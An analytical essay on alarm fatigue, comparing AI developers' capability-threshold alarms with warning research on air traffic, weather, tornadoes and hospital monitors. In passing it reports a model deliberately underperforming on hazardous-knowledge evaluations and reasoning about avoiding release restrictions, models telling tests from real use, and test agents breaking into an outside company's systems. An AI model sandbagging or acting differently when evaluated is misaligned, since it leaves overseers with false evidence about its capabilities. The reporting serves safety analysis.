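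Anthropic tested Opus 4 extensively. The tests included a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, expert red-teaming, long virology tasks, and attempts to evade DNA-order screening. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 36 pages on frontier risk evaluations in the document that accompanied Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4. Anthropic still could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help ASL-3 was meant to guard against, and it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards.

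The question was still open nine months later, when Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 of its policy and described a "zone of ambiguity" between evidence that a model is safe and evidence that it is dangerous. Its models now passed most of the quick and easy tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the test results weren't a strong argument for high risk either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to help settle the question, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time the trial finished.

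This last difficulty could keep an alarm on indefinitely. Suppose a conclusive study takes a year and a company releases a stronger model every four months. By the time the study clears one model, the company has released three more that the study did not test. A finding of danger would apply to the newer models too, because they are more capable, but a finding of safety would not. More frequent releases therefore make biological alarms harder to clear without making them more likely to be true.

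Version 3 kept the ASL-3 safeguards but changed much of what would happen at higher thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, lists the main differences. Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause development or release if it cannot keep risks acceptably low. It now sets out safeguards for only one level beyond current capabilities, rather than two. Protection against theft by the most capable governments, formerly a requirement at a higher level, is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

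Anthropic also removed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. A higher threshold covered models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3 has a single threshold, at roughly the higher level, for models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Removing the lower threshold eliminates a possible false alarm but also some early warning.

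### OpenAI's two cyber alarms

OpenAI has two capability thresholds for cyberattack, High and Critical. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by finding and exploiting serious vulnerabilities automatically. OpenAI judged two successive coding models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, to be very capable but below High. When it released the first, it expected later models to reach High soon.

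The next one set off the alarm. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, the company announced that it would treat the model as High without definitive evidence that it was. Its tests consisted of three sets of challenges, each with what it called a canary threshold:

- professional-level hacking puzzles
- CVE-Bench, in which a model has to find and exploit known types of flaw in web applications
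- the Cyber Range, a set of multi-stage attacks on simulated networks

OpenAI considered success on all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all.

Chance may have affected the date of the crossing. OpenAI, which tested consistency with CVE-Bench, had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model was not consistent enough. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on the benchmark and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap amounts to about three attempts out of 102. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 percentage points, larger than the 3-point gap.

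The Cyber Range gave clearer evidence. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of its 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one, it worked out that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, reverse-engineered it to find its weakness and broke in. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them key memory addresses. However, a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, and the simulated networks lacked the active defences of a well-protected target.

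Outside tests gave mixed results. The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The two models were about equal at finding vulnerabilities and evading detection. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the scenarios in a harder, multi-stage set.

This resembles Gemini 3 Pro's failure on complete attacks. Google DeepMind cleared its model, while OpenAI decided it could not clear its own. The two companies used different tests and thresholds, and the Cyber Range results gave OpenAI further reason for concern. Even so, a careful panel could plausibly have reached either verdict on either model. The companies' responses differed less than their verdicts, because both kept cyber safeguards in place.

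OpenAI's second alarm ended differently. In August 2026 OpenAI warned that Astra might reach Critical, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra did. A Critical model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known vulnerabilities into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. While taking that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. It also found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating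 system.

This evidence is much stronger than a high score on a set of puzzles, because the model did what the threshold describes. A laboratory can test cyber capability directly by watching a model attack a real browser, but it cannot ethically let a novice build a biological weapon to test the model's advice. That is probably the main reason OpenAI could confirm a cyber alarm within weeks while Anthropic's biological alarm remained open for months. OpenAI still judged its own model, but it was reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers, who can check at least that part of the evidence.

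According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company then released Astra on 3 September with stronger safeguards and limited access to its most advanced cyber functions. Even a confirmed alarm at the framework's highest level only delayed the release.

### Whether the first alarms were false or early

The Astra finding makes the February alarm look early rather than false. Less than seven months after OpenAI said it could not rule out High, it had a model at Critical. Anyone who had planned on the assumption that the February alarm was excessive caution would have been badly prepared for September.

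That means the alarm was right as a forecast about OpenAI's models in general, but it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex itself had reached High in February. The later model was stronger, and the evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex was never conclusive. By the strict definition, the February alarm was false if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the capability, no matter how soon a successor acquired it.

The safeguards also make it harder to find out whether the alarm was right. If GPT-5.3-Codex never contributed to a severe attack, that could be because it lacked the capability or because the monitoring and access controls worked. Removing the controls to find out would be irresponsible, so whoever raises a precautionary alarm gives up some of the evidence that could later have shown the alarm was right.

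Google DeepMind's weapons alarm was false by the company's later account, and there was no sign in Gemini 3 Pro that the capability was about to arrive. The company's cyber alert may still prove early, but the predicted threshold crossing had not happened by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Evaluations can also clear a model by mistake. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology or chemistry, and in some cases reasoned explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its release. Refusals can hide a capability too, so OpenAI scores a refusal to answer as a success when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. That rule makes OpenAI less likely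 to miss a dangerous capability but produces more false alarms, and it does not help against a model that answers wrongly on purpose.

### Crying wolf and the loss of trust

Critics have accused developers of exaggerating danger since well before most of these alarms. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would favour it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge a month later, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model for espionage. Both attacked the company's warnings in general rather than a particular threshold decision.

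A capability alarm may also serve as advertising. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Fortune (2026) reported this alongside the company's statement that it did not have definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. Altman's post was more exciting and left out this uncertainty. A reader who remembers only the post, and later learns that nobody established the capability, may feel misled even though OpenAI stated the uncertainty plainly in its own document.

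Williams and Freund report an incentive in the opposite direction. One of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy was that the old version discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold, since this would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A company in that position has reason to stay quiet about a real danger. Companies are probably keen to announce that a model has crossed a threshold when the safeguards are affordable and the result sounds impressive, and much less keen when the announcement would stop them from selling the model.

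OpenAI's handling of Astra counts against the idea that it was merely seeking attention. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, and it warned customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. However, part of the delay came from a two-week pause in some training, which OpenAI began after AI agents taking one of its cyber tests broke into an outside company's systems. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident. Astra was not involved, but the incident would have made any cyber alarm that summer hard to ignore.

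People may distrust AI companies for reasons other than repeated alarms. If the alarms had caused fatigue, people would have responded strongly at first, learned that most alarms lead to nothing, and then responded less. The published behaviour of the three developers does not show this decline. Anthropic kept improving its ASL-3 safeguards after May 2025, and OpenAI strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after February 2026.

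Even so, responses to these alarms may be becoming routine. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for biological and chemical weapons because it had done so with the other models in the GPT-5 series. The model's biology results were close to those of its predecessors. It scored below the median expert on open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, but above the median expert on virology troubleshooting. It is hard to imagine any plausible scores leading OpenAI to remove the safeguards. If the safeguards stay on whatever the tests find, a false alarm does little extra harm, but the people reading the results also have less reason to look closely for signs that a model has become even more dangerous.

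Governments have not shown a strong response that faded after false alarms either, because they were never convinced in the first place. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, and it admits that this mostly did not happen. It blames its own uncertainty, which weakened its public case, and a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth.

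Williams and Freund document one loss of trust. After Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, some people lost confidence in its commitments and complained that it had let the promise appear more binding than it was. Their complaint was about a broken promise rather than a false alarm. The two problems could easily reinforce each other, since an alarm is less credible when nobody believes the prescribed response will follow, but more accurate tests would not restore confidence in the promise.

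The published documents would not reveal early fatigue inside a company, because they appear mainly when a developer releases a model or changes a policy, and they give the final decision. A panel could publish the same sentence about continuing to deploy safeguards whether it examined an alert thoroughly or barely looked at it. A study of fatigue would need the date of each alarm, the time until somebody investigated it, the hours spent, and the alarms that staff dismissed before writing anything for the public. With those figures for a dozen models, researchers could check whether the tenth investigation was shorter than the first.

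### Why developers loosened their commitments

Fatigue is a poor explanation for what Anthropic changed in version 3. People who are tired of an alarm usually neglect the one that keeps sounding, but Anthropic kept the safeguards attached to its longest-standing alarm, the biological and chemical one. The commitments it gave up concerned more advanced capabilities, for which no alarm had yet sounded, and included a pause it had never had to carry out.

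Competition explains the new policy much better than alarm fatigue does, and Anthropic openly gives it as a reason. It argues that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In line with that argument, the new policy commits Anthropic to some of the stronger safeguards only if other companies adopt them or if it has a clear lead. The timing also points to competition. The first version of the policy, in 2023, allowed Anthropic to relax its restrictions because of a competitor only in an extreme emergency. The second version, published in October 2024, broadened this to cover a rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Alarm fatigue cannot have caused that change, because the Opus 4 alarm came seven months later.

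Google DeepMind said its revised thresholds came from better methods that assess real-world harm more directly, while Anthropic said existing methods could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. A fixed threshold with severe consequences is hard to defend when the developer cannot tell whether a model has crossed it. But that uncertainty is as much a reason to improve the tests or widen the safety margin as to soften the consequences, so it doesn't fully explain why Anthropic chose to soften them.

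Commercial pressure is the hardest explanation to isolate, because a company would act much the same whether it feared falling behind in safety research or losing customers. Anthropic cites the first fear, and nobody outside the company can measure the second. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to accept most of the company's justification. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a commitment it would not keep. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without being as transparent about it.

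## How people respond to alarms that are often wrong

How likely an alarm is to be correct depends on how common the dangerous capability is. If a test has 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, 27% of its alarms are correct when 2% of models have the capability, and 95% are correct when half of them do.

The base rate is the share of cases in which the danger is present. For a single new model, it is the probability of danger that a well-informed person would give before seeing the test result. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, the odds after an alarm equal the odds before it, multiplied by the test's power and divided by its false-alarm rate. This test has a power of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 18. A 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49, which an alarm raises to 18 to 49, or about 27%.

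| Chance of the capability before the test | Chance after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 86% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

Seeing no alarm is also less reassuring when the base rate is higher. At a base rate of 50%, nearly one in ten of the models that raise no alarm has the capability.

Ignoring the base rate when judging an alarm is known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates it with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the 99% of sick people who do. Axelsson also found this result surprising.

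Axelsson's main subject was software that detects computer break-ins. A small site with a couple of dozen users might log 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. A detector that caught both and gave a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. If it caught only 70% of break-ins, precision would drop only to 58%. But if it gave a false alarm on one event in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and precision would be 2% even if it caught every break-in. When the danger is this rare, precision depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the share of real cases caught.

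Axelsson believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore every alarm if a large share of them were false, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. No experiments had tested this in computer security, so Axelsson relied on research from places such as power stations and paper mills, and concluded that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

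### When a record of false alarms misleads

Axelsson expected break-ins to remain a tiny share of computer activity, but each generation of AI models is more likely than the last to have dangerous capabilities. If evaluators apply the test with 90% power to 100 models while the base rate is 2%, they get about seven alarms, five of them false. Anyone who remembers those results could fairly say that the test's alarms are usually false. If the evaluators then test 100 stronger models, half of which have the capability, they get 45 true alarms and two or three false ones. The test's error rates haven't changed, but anyone who judges the new alarms by the old ones would wrongly expect most of them to be false.

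Past false alarms are mainly evidence about the test. Google DeepMind's cyber alert went off for four Gemini models that the company then cleared. Those false alarms were a good reason to doubt the older challenges and add harder ones, but a much weaker reason to expect the next, more capable model to be safe.

As models improve, however, a proxy test's false-alarm rate may rise along with the base rate. If the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 50% while the base rate rises from 2% to 50%, precision still increases, from 27% to 64%. If every model sets off the test, precision equals the base rate and an alarm adds no information. A count of past true and false alarms can't show how much each rate has changed, so the developer has to estimate separately how often the test now goes off for harmless models and how likely the new model is to be dangerous.

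### Crying wolf and probability matching

People seldom do this calculation. They learn from the alarms they have experienced, and if most of those were false, they may respond less to the next one. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, credits the name "cry wolf effect" to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who took it from Aesop's fable. According to Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984), when somebody warns people of a threat and then cancels the warning, it loses some credibility and people react less strongly to the next one. Burglars can exploit this weaker response. According to Axelsson, security specialists have long known that the best time to tamper with an alarm system is during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

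How often people respond to an alarm can follow its reliability quite closely. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. If they expected a quarter of the alarms to be true, they responded to about a quarter of them. Psychologists call this probability matching. The other 10% or so took an all-or-none approach.

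Matching, or responding to the same share of alarms as are true, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which alarms are true. If 75% are true, and ignoring a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one, a person who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time, compared with only 62.5% for a person who responds to a random 75% of them (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Matching does more harm when missing a danger is much worse than responding to a false alarm. If ignoring a true alarm is 20 times as bad as responding to one, it is worth responding whenever precision is above 5%. At a precision of 27%, someone who matches would respond to only about a quarter of the true alarms, reducing the effective power of the test from 90% to 24%. If that person kept responding at the same rate after models improved, they would ignore about 33 of the 45 true alarms in the example above.

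These figures are based on the assumption that people choose at random which alarms to answer. Usually people can check other evidence, and later experiments measured, in large part, whether they do.

### Complying with alarms and relying on silence

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguishes compliance, which is acting as though there is danger when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is acting as though there is none when the system is silent. Ideally, compliance would depend only on how often alarms are true, and reliance only on how often silence is correct. If a system gave many false alarms but never missed a danger, people would then comply little with its alarms but rely completely on its silence.

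Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people make this distinction. They asked 32 students to do two tasks at once: keep a drifting target centred with a joystick, and watch a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. If the gauge left its safe range, the student had to press a key as fast as possible. This happened in 40 of the 80 scored trials. One group of students had no help. The others heard a spoken alert from an automated aid, which differed from group to group:

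- a perfect aid
- an aid that caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms
- an aid that gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures

The experimenters told students with a faulty aid which kind of error to expect.

Students with an aid prone to false alarms took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with a perfect aid. Students without any aid took 0.91 seconds on the same trials. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, and the researchers think they were slow because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they accepted 35% of the false alarms.

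The false alarms also reduced reliance. During silent periods, students with the false-alarm-prone aid controlled the target worse than students with the perfect aid, even though their aid never missed a failure and they could safely have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to see the whole system as error-prone, and stop distinguishing between its alarms and its silences. Misses did not affect compliance in this experiment. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its few alarms in 0.37 seconds, and found 95% of the missed failures themselves. Some other experiments have found that misses reduce compliance too, by a smaller amount.

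Overall, students with an aid prone to false alarms were worse at detecting failures than students with no aid, while students with an aid prone to misses did not differ significantly from the unaided group. This is strong evidence that frequent false alarms can make a warning system worse than having none, although each group had only about eight students.

These results don't show that AI developers should prefer misses to false alarms. The students could find a missed failure by looking at the gauge, and a coloured screen showed them after every trial whether they had been right. Nobody gets such prompt feedback about a capability that every test has missed. Missing a failure also had little consequence for a student, whereas missing a dangerous capability could lead to deaths. The loss of reliance may even be helpful if it leads people to keep looking for danger when the tests find nothing,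 provided they have time to look.

### Air traffic controllers and conflict alerts

The students used the aid only during the experiment, but air traffic controllers live with unreliable alerts for years and seem to cope surprisingly well. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may be about to come too close together. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. A cry-wolf effect would have led controllers at the facilities with more false alerts to miss more true ones or respond to them later. Neither happened, and their aircraft did not lose separation more often.

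The controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were already watching the traffic, so the alert was mostly a backup to their own judgement. False alerts probably did little harm because controllers did not depend on the true ones. The comparison covers only five facilities, too few to rule out a small effect.

Alarms in other parts of the air traffic system are much less reliable. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at en-route centres were nuisance alerts, as were 91% of the warnings there about aircraft flying too low. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts false over 11 months in one West African system, so a controller there would have seen a true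 alert about once every five or six months at most. Controllers' good behaviour when 47% of alerts were false is little reason to expect the same when 99% are.

Of the alarms from the aid prone to false alarms, 44% were false, about the same share as the controllers' alerts. The students double-checked and became slower, while the controllers relied on what they could already see. Axelsson's prediction that people will give up on a device when half its alarms are false therefore looks too pessimistic, at least for people who can check.

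### Road salting and the price of fewer false alarms

People who can't check an alarm themselves may give up on it sooner. In one of LeClerc's experiments, students played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided each night whether to salt the roads, with advice from a computer. Salting turned out to be unnecessary on almost 60% of the nights when the computer advised it. On average, the students followed the advice for only three nights before they first went against it, although following it was the best available policy given the costs.

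The obvious remedy is to give the advice less often. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, and LeClerc's dissertation describes the test in detail. Salting a road cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving it unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. The experimenters varied how likely freezing had to be before the computer recommended salting. They analysed the decisions of 354 students over 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing.

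| Computer advises salt when the chance of freezing reaches | Nights with advice to salt | Share of that advice that was false | Freezing nights without advice to salt | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means the advice had no influence, because students who saw it agreed with it no more often than students who didn't. Compliance was significantly higher at 20% and 30% than at either extreme. So there was a cry-wolf effect when the computer recommended salt almost every night, but raising the starting point from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to compliance, trust or the quality of decisions, and it tripled the number of freezing nights without a warning. At 40%, the advice no longer influenced students, although they rated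 the forecasts as highly as at any other level.

A better remedy was to tell the students how likely a freeze was. Among those whose computer advised salt once the chance of a freeze reached 20%, adding the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20. It also closed nearly half the gap between the cost of their decisions and the lowest cost possible. This seems reasonable, because the students could then distinguish a 22% chance from a 50% chance, while the advice alone was the same for both.

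Even the most selective advice in the experiment was wrong more than half the time, so the experiment can't show how people would treat a system that rarely gives false alarms. Showing people probabilities can also discourage justified precautions. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, when the chance of freezing was low but still high enough to justify salting (about 17% to 23%), students who saw the probability salted less than students who saw only a temperature forecast. A safety panel told there was a 20% chance of a catastrophic capability might make the same mistake, because 20% sounds unlikely.

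### Tornado warnings

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false, meaning that no tornado touches down in the area and period the warning covers. This share varies from place to place, so researchers can look for a cry-wolf effect in a setting where lives are at stake.

The most worrying result is that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false, according to *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which analysed casualties from 1986 to 2004. An increase of one standard deviation in that share (a typical amount of variation between areas) went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, after adjustment for other differences. False alarms mattered about as much as the length of advance warning. The study concludes that the National Weather Service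 could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

Casualties are an indirect measure, since they don't show who heard a warning or what anyone did about it. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people, within a month of a storm, what they had done during it (*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 2015). Residents of counties where a larger share of warnings were false were less likely to take shelter or any other protective action. The estimate implies that the odds of taking some action were about 18% lower for every ten-percentage-point increase in that share.

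The residents did not seem to know how unreliable their warnings were. Almost 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and the actual share of false warnings did not predict their ratings once Trainor and colleagues controlled for other factors. Conscious distrust therefore does not obviously explain the difference in behaviour. People may have learned to react less without noticing, or the counties may have differed in ways the analysis did not capture. Trainor and colleagues urge caution, and note that much earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no cry-wolf effect.

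*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports a larger survey, of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, with results that conflict with theirs. Neither the actual share of false warnings in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. However, about 87% of warnings were false in the average participant's county, and for around 30% of participants every warning had been false. Because nearly everyone surveyed lived with very unreliable warnings, the survey had little chance of detecting the effect of slightly better ones.

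The tornado evidence makes a cry-wolf effect plausible but not certain. It also shows that people's opinions about alarms are a poor substitute for records of what they do. A developer's safety staff might sincerely say they still take alerts seriously while spending less and less time investigating each one.

How people interpret a false alarm may also matter. Most people who defined the term for Trainor and colleagues also commented on blame. Some saw a false alarm as a reasonable warning about a storm that happened to miss, while others saw it as misinformation or even a lie. People disagree in the same way about whether AI companies cry wolf.

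### Discounting, desensitization and workload

A slow or weak response to an alarm can have quite different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Some discounting of alarms is justified. If 2% of a detector's alarms are true, it makes sense to put less effort into each than if 95% were, and telling staff to treat every alarm as an emergency would waste their time. A more precise test would help, as would more information about each alarm, like the probabilities that helped the road-salting students. Discounting is not justified when people judge a detector by an outdated track record, or when missing a real danger would be so harmful that even an improbable alarm warrants a full response. An AI developer can keep people from relying on an outdated record by stating how the new model differs from those that set off earlier false alarms.

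Desensitization is a weaker reaction caused by repetition itself, beyond what the alarm's reliability justifies. The tornado residents may be an example, since their behaviour matched the local share of false warnings better than their beliefs did. If so, better information would not help much, because their beliefs had not changed. Reducing the number of alarms that need no action is more promising, and it is better done early because lost trust may be hard to recover. When LeClerc gave students a run of poor forecasts and then better ones, their trust did not return.

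None of these studies cleanly separates desensitization from justified discounting. Researchers would have to hold an alarm's precision constant and compare responses after few and many repetitions, which is easier with hospital response times than with tornado warnings. The laboratory results may also exaggerate the problem for AI developers. Dixon's students heard dozens of alarms in one session and responded in seconds. A safety panel may see five a year and spend weeks on each, which gives it more time to think, though its members may forget earlier alarms before the next one.

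A heavy workload can weaken responses even if every alarm is true. A person with ten urgent cases and time for three will neglect seven, and an alarm flood in a process plant is an extreme version of this. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports a simulation that assumes human reviewers tire as cases accumulate. In that simulation, asking a reviewer about every case was less safe than asking about fewer. More reviewers or better prioritization can relieve overload, but a more precise test helps only if it also reduces the number of cases.

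A developer could check its own records to find out why investigations are short. If they get shorter as an indicator's precision falls, that suggests discounting. If they get shorter with each repetition while precision stays the same, desensitization is more likely. If they are short only when several are open at once, the panel is probably overworked. Raising the alert threshold is the easiest response to all three, but it always increases the risk of a miss. If the panel is overworked, the developer could avoid that increase by hiring another reviewer.

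## What hospital monitors show about alarm fatigue

A single intensive-care bed can produce more audible alarms in a day than the safety panel in the earlier example, which receives about five a year, would receive in 30 years. Monitors log every alarm, and researchers can film how staff respond. Hospitals therefore offer direct evidence on whether frequent alarms slow people's responses and how far an institution can cut alarms before patients are harmed.

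### Why bedside monitors sound so often

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from 461 patients in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. They counted 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which comes to 187 per occupied bed per day.

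Hospital monitors produce so many alarms partly because each one checks many readings against many limits. A monitor tracks heart rhythm, heart rate, breathing, blood oxygen and several blood pressures at once, and most of these have both an upper and a lower limit. Any reading outside its limits for a few seconds sets off an alarm. This is like a framework in which any one of many indicators can raise an alarm, except that a monitor repeats its tests all day.

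Staff often leave alarm limits at their default values. One patient with a lasting irregular heartbeat had an average heart rate of 130 to 135, but nobody raised the upper limit from the hospital's default of 130. The patient's monitor gave 15,433 alarms for a high heart rate and another 15,296 for the irregular rhythm, which staff already knew about. Together, these came to 211 alarms an hour for six days.

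Other alarms come from artefacts, which are false signals caused by something other than the patient's condition. Toothbrushing, for example, can produce a trace that looks like a lethal heart rhythm. Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. Poor signals explained few of these. More often, the monitor's software failed to use all seven views of the heart that its electrodes provided. Among the false alarms for a stopped heart that the researchers checked for this problem, 91% had at least one view that plainly showed heartbeats. One patient, whose heartbeats looked small in most of the views, accounted for 45% of the alarms reviewed, so the 88.8% might have been quite different in another month.

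*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, a study of alarms on a surgical ward, notes that manufacturers also deliberately choose settings with low specificity, accepting many false alarms in order to catch nearly every emergency. This choice is defensible for any one alarm but causes trouble when it is made for all of them.

Some alarms remain on monitors after the original reason for them is gone. In the 1960s doctors believed that certain extra heartbeats led to deadly rhythms, so manufacturers built alarms for them. A trial published in 1989 then found more deaths among patients who took drugs for abnormal rhythms than among those who took a placebo, and doctors came to think the extra beats needed no action. In 2013 these alarms still made up a third of the San Francisco total, although the hospital had silenced them.

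Even a correct alarm may call for no action. The reviewed alarms included 3,861 for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill. Of these, 502 were true, but 334 of the true ones came from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Among the remaining 168, only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening emergencies, and they happened to six patients, five of whom died. A nurse who ignored all 3,861 alarms would have been right more than 99% of the time but would have missed these 12 emergencies.

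### Deaths linked to alarms

*Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, describes what can happen when staff do not respond to alarms. In 2010 a 60-year-old man was in intensive care with a head injury when his heart rate rose quickly and his blood oxygen fell. Both changes set off alarms. Staff came an hour later, after another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing, and by then he had irreversible brain damage.

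Hospitals reported 98 alarm-related events to the Commission between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which ended in death. The Commission named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor. But hospitals mostly report such events voluntarily, and the Commission warned against drawing conclusions about how often they happen. Some of the other causes it listed have little to do with fatigue. In 30 of the events the alarm system was missing or inadequate, and in 25 staff could not hear the alarm everywhere they needed to. In 36, somebody had inappropriately turned the alarm off, which may well have been a response to too many alarms.

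National counts are no more reliable. The Commission's alert cites 566 alarm-related deaths reported to the US Food and Drug Administration between January 2005 and June 2010. ECRI (2013), which studies medical device safety, gave a figure of 216 reports from manufacturers for the same period. Either figure justifies taking unanswered alarms seriously, but neither can show how many of these patients would have lived if their monitors had sounded less often beforehand.

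### What nurses do when an alarm sounds

Death reports work backwards from the outcome. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, studied whether frequent alarms slow people down in ordinary work. They filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients in patients' rooms at a children's hospital for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. Of the alarms about patients' condition, only 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward.

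The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. For each, they counted the patient's non-actionable alarms over the previous two hours and timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters answered within |
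|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

In intensive care, the pattern is what we would expect from alarm fatigue. On the ward, however, nurses answered half the alarms from the patients with the noisiest monitors as fast as they answered anyone else's, but left a quarter of them unanswered for almost an hour or longer. This looks more like nurses choosing which alarms to answer quickly than paying less attention to all of them.

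The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients were. Either could produce the same pattern without any fatigue. A nurse busy with one child can't answer another's alarms, and nurses may already know that a child whose monitor has sounded 80 times in two hours is restless.

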